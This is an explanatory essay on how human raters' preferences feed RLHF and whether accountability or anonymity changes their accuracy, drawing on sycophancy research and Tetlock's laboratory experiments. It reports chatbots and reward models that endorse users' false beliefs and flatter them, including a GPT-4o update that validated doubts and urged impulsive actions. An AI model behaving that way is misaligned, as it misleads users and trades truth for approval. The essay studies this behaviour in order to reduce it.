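# Does accountability or anonymity make human raters of AI outputs more accurate?

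## How people rate AI outputs, and what accountability and anonymity mean

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to read pairs of answers and record which one is better. Each recorded choice is called a preference label. Developers train new models on these labels and use similar ratings to test finished models, so a mistake that enough raters make can affect how a product behaves. Employers can try to make raters more careful by asking for reasons, attaching a name to each rating, checking a sample, or tying pay to the results. They can instead let people rate anonymously. Psychologists have studied for decades whether such arrangements improve judgment, though mostly in settings other than AI rating.

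For example, a user with a cold might tell a chatbot that antibiotics will clear it up and ask how soon to expect relief. A paid rater, with a queue of other pairs waiting, has to choose between two answers. Answer A promises improvement within two or three days of starting the tablets. Answer B explains that viruses cause colds, that antibiotics do not act on viruses, and that the cold will usually pass without antibiotics. B is right, but A is friendlier and answers the question the user asked.

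A rater who clicks on A rewards sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied stance even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgment.

### From a label to a trained model

The usual training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Second, if more than one person has ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a second AI system that gives any answer a score predicting how well raters would like it. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot to produce more answers that score highly. Some newer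 methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' judgments, but they depend on those judgments just as heavily.

The third step needs a rule for turning choices into numbers. The most common is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards. If they are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If 60 of 100 raters choose A, the formula matches that split when A's reward exceeds B's by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

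Whether that gap does harm depends on the fourth step. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales, where β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose the chatbot could give only A or B and began equally likely to give either. With β at 1, it would come to give A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who preferred A. With β at 5, it would give A about 88% of the time. Real training is messier, since a reward model learns from limited data and has to cover many prompts at once, but pushing harder for reward still amplifies the raters' preference.

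Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsing answers received the higher average reward. They then generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they generated more candidates, the selected answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

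### Haste and shared bias

Raters can get the antibiotics question wrong in different ways. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who considers some fraction of the pairs carefully and in effect chooses at random for the rest. Suppose that careful raters choose B 80% of the time, but that raters rush 30% of all labels and choose at random. B's share then falls to 71%. The reward model learns a smaller gap than it should, and the developer needs more labels to measure that gap well. B still wins, because this sort of random error shrinks the measured preference without reversing it.

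Bias that many raters share can reverse it. They may all like A because it is warm or reads well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data. Raters may also share the user's mistaken belief that antibiotics cure colds. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this last problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because the rater is then certain to share the user's misconception.

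Hiring more raters does not remove a bias that they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through the arithmetic in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters whose probability of choosing a given answer has shifted by δ, the overall probability shifts by f times δ, however many labels there are. If a fifth of the labels carry a shift of 15 percentage points, a pair that should divide raters evenly splits them 53 to 47, and the reward gap is 0.12 instead of zero. Shared working conditions also make extra raters less useful, because raters who work side by side tend to err together. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group, and they are worth about 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrations. The paper is about distressed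 raters, for whom nobody has yet measured such a shift, but the arithmetic holds for any bias that raters share.

Accountability could plausibly reduce random ratings, but its effect on shared bias is much harder to predict. If raters all answer to one employer and all make the same guess about what that employer wants to see, they develop a new shared bias.

### What an accurate rating is

Accuracy here means how often ratings match a standard set independently of the rater. The antibiotics pair has such a standard because the medical question is settled. Many pairs have none, such as a plain letter of condolence and an effusive one, where sensible people will choose differently and neither choice is an error.

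Differences in taste may not explain all disagreement between raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some raters have no settled preference and form one on the spot because they have to give an answer. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They do not think this discredits ratings in general. When raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use a form that does not distort those views, disagreement is mostly random error. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer plausibly meet those conditions.

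Coyne adds that what counts as an accurate rating depends on the raters' role. If raters judge cases on the designers' behalf because the designers lack the time, an accurate rating is the one the designers would have given, and the designers may overrule any other. If raters supply evidence, it has to match either the facts or what the community believes. But raters might also have some authority of their own as a representative sample of the public, in which case there is no outside answer for them to match.

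This affects how an employer can check raters' work. A gold question is a task with a known answer that the employer hides among the ordinary ones. Coyne observes that when the designers write the answers, these questions test how well raters reproduce the designers' views. Agreement between raters is a reasonable sign of quality on questions of fact, but a poor one when the raters are there to represent a divided public, because penalising dissent then discards the information the employer hired them to provide.

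Another method, proposed by Liu and colleagues, is to show raters the same pair twice and check whether they make the same choice. This is a fair test of how carefully they rate, even on matters of taste, but it can't detect sycophancy, because a rater who always prefers flattery is consistent. Claims that accountability makes raters more accurate are therefore easiest to assess on pairs like the antibiotics one, where the truth is known and the pleasing answer is false.

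### The parts of accountability

Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's judgments to someone else. The term covers many arrangements. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts by the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers, breaks it down into who answers to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for success or failure.

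Raters' working conditions can vary in at least four ways. Raters may have to record a rationale, or reason for their choice, either in free text or by quoting the words that decided it. They may be identifiable, meaning that a particular audience can trace a rating to the person who gave it. Someone may check their ratings against gold questions or an expert's verdict. Their pay or employment may also depend on the result, through a bonus for raters who pass and removal from the pool for those who fail. An employer who introduces all four at once can't tell which of them made a difference.

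Experimenters can separate the effect of having to justify a rating from the effect of being identifiable. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues, in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, had students write a short essay and then grade it themselves. One group expected to defend their grades by name to an expert reader, another expected to defend them in writing but anonymously, and a third did not expect to explain them. On an 11-step scale, the average grades were 7.21, 7.94 and 8.27, respectively. The named students graded themselves significantly lower than either of the other groups, which did not differ reliably from each other. Having to give reasons therefore had little effect unless the students could be identified. A lower grade is not necessarily more accurate, and people have a stake in their own essays that they lack in a chatbot's answers, so the result may not apply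 directly to people rating AI outputs. The study's design is more useful here than its result. *The social context of accountability*, a study of people who rate employees' performance, made a similar distinction between raters who expected feedback on their justifications and raters who expected a reward.

The timing of accountability also matters. Under pre-decisional accountability, the rater knows before opening the two answers about antibiotics that a reviewer will ask about the choice. Under post-decisional accountability, the rater learns this only after choosing A, when it is too late to look anything up. Any extra effort then naturally goes into defensive bolstering, which is a search for arguments in favour of a judgment already made, such as that A was more polite and did answer the question.

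Accountability also varies in what the reviewer checks. Under process accountability, the reviewer checks how the rater decided, such as whether they looked up if antibiotics work on colds. Under outcome accountability, the reviewer checks only whether the decision was right, by comparing the click with a doctor's verdict. A rater who guessed B passes the outcome check but fails the process check, while one who chose A after consulting a bad source in good faith may do the opposite.

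### Anonymous to whom?

A rater is anonymous to an audience that cannot identify them. Any claim of anonymity has to name the audience, because a rater can be anonymous to one audience and identifiable to another. In their first experiment, Sedikides and colleagues told the unaccountable students to label their booklets with a five-digit number they chose themselves, and promised that the grades would go to another university, where researchers at their own could not access them. In the second experiment, the anonymous grades went to a particular reader who could not tell whose they were.

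Paid raters are seldom anonymous in the stronger sense, because somebody has to pay them. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, large AI companies rely on outside vendors to staff much of this work, and the preference datasets open to analysis do not reliably include rater identifiers. A vendor can therefore know exactly who a rater is while a researcher studying the labels does not. The table below lists the main audiences. Its last two columns are conjecture about motives.

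| Audience | What it may know | What the rater could fear | What the rater could want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer or vendor | Name, bank details, every rating | Loss of pay or work | Bonuses, more tasks |
| Developer of the model | A worker number, or only the labels | Removal from the project | A say in how the model behaves |
| Other raters | Nothing, or one another's verdicts on the same item | Looking careless or out of step | Respect, help with hard cases |
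| The user who wrote the prompt | Usually nothing, unless the user is also the rater | Giving offence | The sense of having pleased someone |
| The public | Usually nothing | Abuse over a contested rating | Credit for the work |

A promise of anonymity or a warning of accountability also works only as far as raters believe it. In the third essay experiment of Sedikides and colleagues, 49 students in the anonymous-but-accountable group answered a question about whether they would have to justify their grades, and 21 reported that they would not. Of 44 students who did not have to explain their grades, 16 thought that they did. Raters who are always paid through a named account have better reason than these students to doubt a promise of anonymity.

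### Thinking harder, or saying what is safe

Philip Tetlock, whose theory of accountability guides much of the laboratory work, told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that being held accountable "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good." *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviews 266 experiments from articles published between 1970 and 2016, before developers began training chatbots on preference labels.

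Accountability might make raters think harder. A rater who expects awkward questions may check the claim about antibiotics, find that the friendly answer is false, and choose B. Accountability might instead make raters conform, so that they spend the extra effort working out what the reviewer would like and move their ratings towards it. Tetlock and Mellers describe much the same contrast among intelligence analysts, between a change in how they think and a change in what they say they think. There is some evidence of conformity from outside the student samples usually used in laboratory studies. *Do the Right Thing*, which put advertising agency staff through a simulated meeting about copy, found that accountability can lead people to stress the information most acceptable to those they answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

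The two expectations are hard to tell apart. If the employer's guidelines emphasize warmth, a rater who wants to avoid criticism will choose A. If the reviewer is known to be strict about facts, the same rater will choose B without thinking about colds, and the label will look the same as a careful rater's. To separate the two, an experiment needs cases in which the answer the audience is known to prefer is not the accurate one. Anonymity creates a similar problem, because a rater whom nobody can trace is free to choose B when it is unwelcome, but also free to choose at random.

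## What preference data show about raters rewarding sycophancy

Employers have little reason to hold raters accountable for rewarding sycophancy if raters rarely do it. Researchers have measured how often it happens by checking whether existing preference labels favour answers that agree with the user, and by showing raters pairs of answers in which only one agrees. Most effects they found are modest, and some disappear or reverse depending on what the user claimed and who is rating. But training can turn a modest preference into a large change in a chatbot's behaviour.

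### Early evidence from Anthropic's data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided the first systematic evidence. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more empathetic, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the two answers were otherwise alike.

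Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted their choices better. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user but otherwise matched its rival would win at most about 56% of the time. These figures don't measure how often raters made mistakes, since many of the users were presumably right.

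To test cases where the user is wrong, Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, ranging from easy ones, such as the belief that vaccines are dangerous, to hard ones, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph that endorsed it and one that refuted it and explained why. The endorsing paragraph was the best of 4,096 attempts, so it was unusually persuasive. Five crowdworkers judged each pair and usually preferred the refutation, but they did so less often when the misconception was harder.

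These crowdworkers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so they had no feelings of their own to protect. Their instructions asked only which answer was better and told them not to check facts elsewhere. They therefore probably made many of their errors because they didn't know the facts and a persuasive paragraph fooled them. Accountability might lead a rater to look something up, but it can't help much if the rater has no way to do so.

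The researchers also scored the paragraphs with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. The sycophantic paragraph scored higher than a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair because a one-line correction gives the user almost nothing. The sycophantic paragraph usually scored lower than corrections with an explanation, though on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

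### Whether the user is right

Raters may also reward warmth without endorsing anything false. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. Preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones. The study found no difference in how often the answers suggested indirect courses of action or accepted the user's framing of the problem.

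In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how far answers went along with users' claims. The grader first assessed whether each claim was valid, because it is not a mistake to agree with a user who is right or to comfort someone in distress. It then scored each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

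They applied this method to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena is an open website where users vote between two answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and was designed to study differences in values. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out ties.

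| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference for agreement was harmless. On valid factual claims, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. These raters may just have been rewarding a chatbot for confirming something true.

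The datasets differ when the user is wrong. On invalid claims about morals and personal relationships, the margin in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which implies that it won at least 62% of comparisons that were not ties. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer. High stakes had no consistent effect either. As users' claims became more consequential, the overall margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

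Preferred answers do seem to be more agreeable on average. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the main comparison with two other AI graders and found the same pattern in all three datasets. However, the graders often disagreed about which answer in a particular pair was more validating, so the figures for narrow groups of claims deserve less confidence than the overall ones.

Even accurate ratings could make a chatbot sycophantic. If most users in a dataset are right, and raters correctly prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model could learn that agreement in general earns reward and apply that lesson to users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model to test it. The remedy would be to include more cases in which the user needs correcting.

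### Flattery on matters of opinion

In ordinary preference data, the more agreeable answer may also be longer, clearer or better informed. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to remove these differences. They generated 100 questions in which the user expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to agree more with the user, and then rewrote that version to remove the agreeable language. Three raters compared each pair of rewritten versions, and the majority choice was used.

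The majority of human raters chose the more sycophantic version about 50% of the time, while three AI evaluators chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. On this evidence, replacing human raters with the AI evaluators of 2025 would have produced more flattery, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid human bias by taking feedback from explicit rules or other models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report 74.1% agreement between raters on the sycophancy pairs, after removing ties and three-way splits. They counted a unanimous verdict as full agreement and a two-to-one verdict as two-thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on that measure, because a quarter of their verdicts would be unanimous. The raters may therefore have had no consistent preference between the two versions, and the result is not good evidence that human raters see through flattery. Most of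 the questions also had no right answer, so the result reflects raters' taste more than their accuracy.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the least consistent raters moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Raters with no real view about a flattering answer can therefore bias the data if something about the task nudges them in the same direction.

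In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, raters had to justify each choice in writing, and the instructions warned that the researchers could not accept submissions without enough detail or care. The raters had also passed a test for AI tasks, and at least 99% of their previous work on the recruitment platform had been approved. The 50% figure comes from selected raters who had to give reasons. The study had no comparison group that gave none, so it is unknown whether requiring reasons, a form of accountability, made any difference.

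### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues work out when a bias in labels, such as a 55% preference for sycophancy, leads to a gap in reward and then to a change in the model's behaviour.

When the user is wrong in a prompt, some possible answers agree with the user and others correct the mistake. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can show which group raters favour. If p is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are positive when agreement usually wins and negative when correction does. These log-odds can be averaged over all such pairs, with more weight on answers that the original chatbot produces more often. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones, so a positive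 average means that the reward model favours agreement.

Because the scores are averaged, agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less reward. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win about 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the absurd one, and their weighted average is about −0.09, so the reward model gives agreement a slightly lower average score than correction.

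The next step is training. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving too far from the original chatbot's behaviour, and a smaller penalty lets the reward model change the chatbot more. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another. Training then changes the odds of an agreeing answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / KL penalty)

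If raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a KL penalty of 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise about 7.4-fold. A chatbot that originally agreed with the mistaken user 30% of the time would now agree about 76% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other preference rates, with the same penalty and starting point.

| Raters choose the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Odds of agreeing multiply by | Chatbot agrees after training |
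|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 0.13 | 5% |
| 48% | −0.08 | 0.45 | 16% |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 2.2 | 49% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 58 | 96% |

On these assumptions, an intervention that moved raters from 55% to 50% would be very valuable, even though it would change only one choice in twenty. An experiment would need many ratings to detect such a small change.

The same arithmetic shows how greater care could increase sycophancy. Suppose careful raters would choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, but raters rush 30% of the labels and choose at random. Raters then choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time overall, and the trained chatbot agrees about 88% of the time. If accountability stopped the rushing and did nothing else, those figures would rise to 60% and about 96%. Greater care would reduce sycophancy in this example only if careful raters preferred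 the correction.

This heavily simplified example assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can fit any pattern of preferences, and training that reaches its theoretical optimum. It also ignores differences within each group. With real answers, a few exceptionally high scores can decide the outcome under strong training pressure, even if the average reward favors the opposite outcome. The result also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. A chatbot that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7% in the 55% case, so training has much less to amplify when a chatbot is already confident of the facts.

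### Checking the prediction against real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested this theory in the experiment with 64 endorsing and 64 correcting answers, where 30 to 40% of questions tilted towards agreement with the mistaken user. They produced both sets with the same language model, telling it either to support the user's stance or to put accuracy first. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added that they thought so but weren't sure. In others, the user challenged the chatbot's first answer and asked whether it was sure. These challenges produced slightly more tilt towards agreement.

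Three public reward models of different designs and sizes, all trained on human comparisons, gave similar results. The researchers selected the highest-scoring answers, but they also compared a chatbot before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards.

I'm wary of reading the 30 to 40% as a rate of human error, because it describes reward models' scores, not raters' choices.

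The opposite instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers, so part of the tilt could come from a preference for encouraging language. Some prompts contained no factual mistake, such as one that asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue. Commercial developers also often use much larger reward models than these.

Sharma and colleagues found less consistent results in Anthropic's own system. Using the Claude 2 reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three forms of sycophancy they measured. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so raters' preferences can't be the only source of sycophancy.

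Developers could also adjust the reward instead of changing how raters work. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the 55% example, the penalty would be 0.20, and the chatbot would go on agreeing 30% of the time. This is difficult because the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong.

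### Users who rate their own chats

Ordinary users also rate chatbots, often with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They don't have to defend the rating to anyone, and they may hold a mistaken belief that the chatbot has just confirmed.

OpenAI gave such ratings a larger role in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

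OpenAI called this account an early assessment and said that changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. It described thumbs data as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but acknowledged that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". It did not publish a measurement of how much the thumbs data contributed.

Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. Unlike the users, the testers answered to an employer, but they were also experienced model designers who knew how the company wanted the model to behave, so their better judgment could easily have come from expertise rather than accountability.

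More recent evidence suggests that users don't always reward extra flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, some one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some had no chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic one.

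Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, about as much as the average of the 102 other models Conlon and Schwardmann tested. They suggest that existing products may be close to the level users like best, so they do not conclude that people dislike flattery. Participants also had a concrete decision to make, which may have led them to value useful information more than someone seeking reassurance would.

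The Chatbot Arena results look worse, with a 23-point margin on invalid moral claims. Its users vote without having to justify themselves, and they judge replies to their own prompts. Either could explain the worse results, but so could the differences between Chatbot Arena and the other datasets in the users, the questions and the models that supplied the answers.

### What the labels leave out

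Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe sycophancy as a relation between the content of a prompt and the content of a response, so researchers can look for it in old datasets using only the text. But accountability concerns the rater's situation, and preference datasets rarely record whether raters gave their names, expected their ratings to be checked or had to give reasons for them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that the instructions and the choice of raters help explain why their three datasets differ. That is plausible, but the instructions and raters varied together, and the researchers did not assign raters at random. Comparing separate experiments also reveals little about the effect of giving reasons. The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had to justify their choices, while the crowdworkers who judged the 266 misconceptions only had to say which answer was better, but the first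 group judged flattering language about opinions and the second judged persuasive falsehoods.

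## Laboratory experiments on expecting to justify a judgment

Laboratory experiments randomly assign participants to be accountable or not, which provides a comparison that preference datasets lack. Typically, some participants expect to explain their answers to another person afterwards, while the rest believe that nobody could trace their answers to them. Most participants are students, and they judge defendants, essay writers or public policies rather than chatbot answers. Findings about when accountability helps are therefore more likely to carry over to AI rating than the size of any particular effect.

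### Three ways to cope with an audience

Tetlock compared the decision-maker to a politician. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the 1985 essay that set out the theory, Tetlock assumed that people want the approval of those they answer to and, other things being equal, prefer to get it with little effort. How they seek approval depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

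If people know what the audience thinks and have not yet committed themselves to a position, the easiest course is to adopt the audience's view, which Tetlock called the acceptability heuristic. If they have already committed themselves, changing their minds would make them look inconsistent, so they put most of their effort into defending their position, which is known as defensive bolstering. If they have not committed themselves and don't know what the audience thinks, they have to imagine a critic's likely objections and check whether their position survives them. Tetlock called this preemptive self-criticism, and it is the only one of the three responses that gives people a reason to look for their own mistakes.

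*Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy* (Fredholm, 1998) describes an experiment on the effect of the audience, which Tetlock published in 1983. Participants wrote down their thoughts on three controversial issues and marked their positions on attitude scales. One group expected to stay anonymous. The others expected to justify their views face to face to someone liberal, someone conservative, or someone whose politics they did not know. People who knew the listener's politics moved their stated positions towards the listener's, and their thinking became no more complex. People who did not know kept their positions but thought in more complex ways.

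"Complex" here refers to integrative complexity, which researchers score from 1 to 7 according to how many sides of an issue a person recognises and how well they connect them. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) gives examples about capital punishment. A statement that execution is simply barbaric scores 1. A statement that some crimes deserve death, but that executing the innocent is a worry, scores 3. To score 5, a statement must give some account of when one consideration should outweigh the other. In the interview with Beck, qualifiers such as "however" and "although" serve as a rough sign of complexity in political speeches. Neither method measures whether a judgment is correct, and views on capital punishment can't be checked against a correct answer.

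### Warnings before and after the evidence

Tetlock's other 1983 experiment examined the primacy effect, a recognised error in which people give early evidence more weight just because it came first. Participants read about a murder trial and then rated how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Some read the evidence of guilt first, some read the evidence of innocence first, and some read the two kinds mixed at random. One group did not expect to justify the rating, another learned before reading the evidence that they would have to, and a third learned this only after reading it.

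Fredholm reports that the order of the evidence swayed participants who were not held accountable and those who received the late warning, but not those who received the early warning, who also remembered the case in more detail. If accountability had only made people more careful about what they said, the late warning should have worked as well as the early one. Its failure suggests that the early warning changed how people read the evidence.

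Timing mattered in the same way in Tetlock's 1985 experiment on over-attribution, the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their beliefs or character and neglect the pressures on them. Participants read an essay for or against affirmative action. Those who did not expect to justify their impressions tended to infer that the writer believed the essay's position, even when they knew the writer had not chosen it. Participants made more allowance for the writer's situation if they learned before reading that they would have to justify their impressions, but not if they learned afterwards.

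A third experiment, by Tetlock and Kim in 1987, comes closer to measuring rating accuracy. Participants predicted how particular people had answered a personality test, so the researchers could compare each prediction with a real answer. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability* that accountable participants predicted more accurately and had more realistic confidence in their predictions. These gains were associated with more complex thinking.

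On this evidence, an employer who wants careful ratings should tell raters before they start that their ratings will be reviewed. Unexpectedly asking raters to defend a rating they have already made would do little to improve it. But paid raters judge many pairs of outputs in a row, so the request would also serve as advance warning for the remaining pairs. The experiments tested single judgments, so they do not show how long the effect of a warning would last.

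### What people do once they have taken a stand

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger tested all three responses in one experiment. Their 325 participants considered affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected no discussion of their views. The rest expected to justify them to another participant who was consistently liberal, who was consistently conservative, or whose opinions they did not know. Half of each group wrote down their thoughts before marking their positions, and the other half did so afterwards. In the table, complexity is scored from 1 to 7. Attitudes are also scored out of 7, with higher scores being more liberal.

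| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Attitude, thoughts first | Attitude, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Participants wrote the most complex thoughts when they did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a stand. Even they averaged 2.05 for complexity, well below the 3 given for clearly seeing two sides. Among participants who took a stand first, accountability made thinking simpler, although the difference was only marginal for the conservative audience. Unaccountable participants wrote thoughts of similar complexity in either order, so taking a stand did not simplify thinking by itself.

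All the accountable participants knew about the coming discussion before they took a stand, whereas the late group in the murder trial experiment learned about accountability only after reading the evidence. Knowing early did not stop people from bolstering their position once they had recorded it. Raters are in a similar situation when a form asks them to choose first and explain second.

In an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw, which Tetlock and colleagues cite, people playing managers were most likely to put more money into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. Raters on short contracts who face a strict reviewer may feel similar pressure to defend a bad rating.

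Participants who wrote their thoughts before taking a stand moved about 0.7 points towards the liberal listener and 0.4 points towards the conservative one, while those who took a stand first did not shift reliably. This surprised the researchers because Tetlock had described conformity as a shortcut, which implied that people would conform whether or not they had time to think. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issues from the listener's side and had absorbed some of that perspective. If so, giving raters more time won't necessarily make their ratings more independent, because they may spend it working out what the reviewer thinks.

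The comparison with unaccountable participants has two weaknesses. Accountable participants signed their names, while unaccountable ones used a number they chose themselves and were told that researchers at another institution would analyse their answers. The two groups therefore differed both in whether they had to give reasons and in whether they were identifiable, which the essay-grading experiments of Sedikides and colleagues varied separately. The unaccountable participants were also told nothing about anyone else's opinion, so some of the accountable participants' movement towards the liberal or conservative listener might have come from thinking about that listener's view rather than from accountability.

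### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments done by the end of the 1990s. They concluded that people are most likely to think hard and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable for it. They also found that five characteristics of the audience matter.

- The audience's views should be unknown. Otherwise people can save themselves trouble by repeating them.
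- The audience should want accuracy. Raters who think that a reviewer mainly wants speed, or a quiet life, will prepare for that instead.
- The audience should care about how people reached the judgment more than about a particular result. Other experiments compare process and outcome accountability directly.
- The audience should be reasonably well informed. A rater has no need to anticipate a medical objection if the reviewer knows less about colds than the rater does.
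- The audience should have a legitimate reason to ask. People who find the questions intrusive or arbitrary may do the minimum, or put their effort into getting around the check.

These conditions make careful thought more likely, but it can correct only those errors that people have the knowledge and training to avoid. For example, it can stop them from judging a defendant on the first few facts, because they already have the rest of the evidence.

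### More thought and a worse answer

Thinking more can also make judgments worse. In the dilution effect, irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned details that an earlier group had judged useless for predicting grades, for example that he was cheerful, played tennis a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. The researchers told participants to predict the average grade, 3.0, if they found nothing useful in the description.

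The table shows how far predictions were from 3.0, in either direction. A larger number means participants drew a stronger conclusion from what they read.

| Information about Robert | Not accountable | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of study only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Hours plus irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Hours plus facts pointing the other way | 0.18 | 0.08 |
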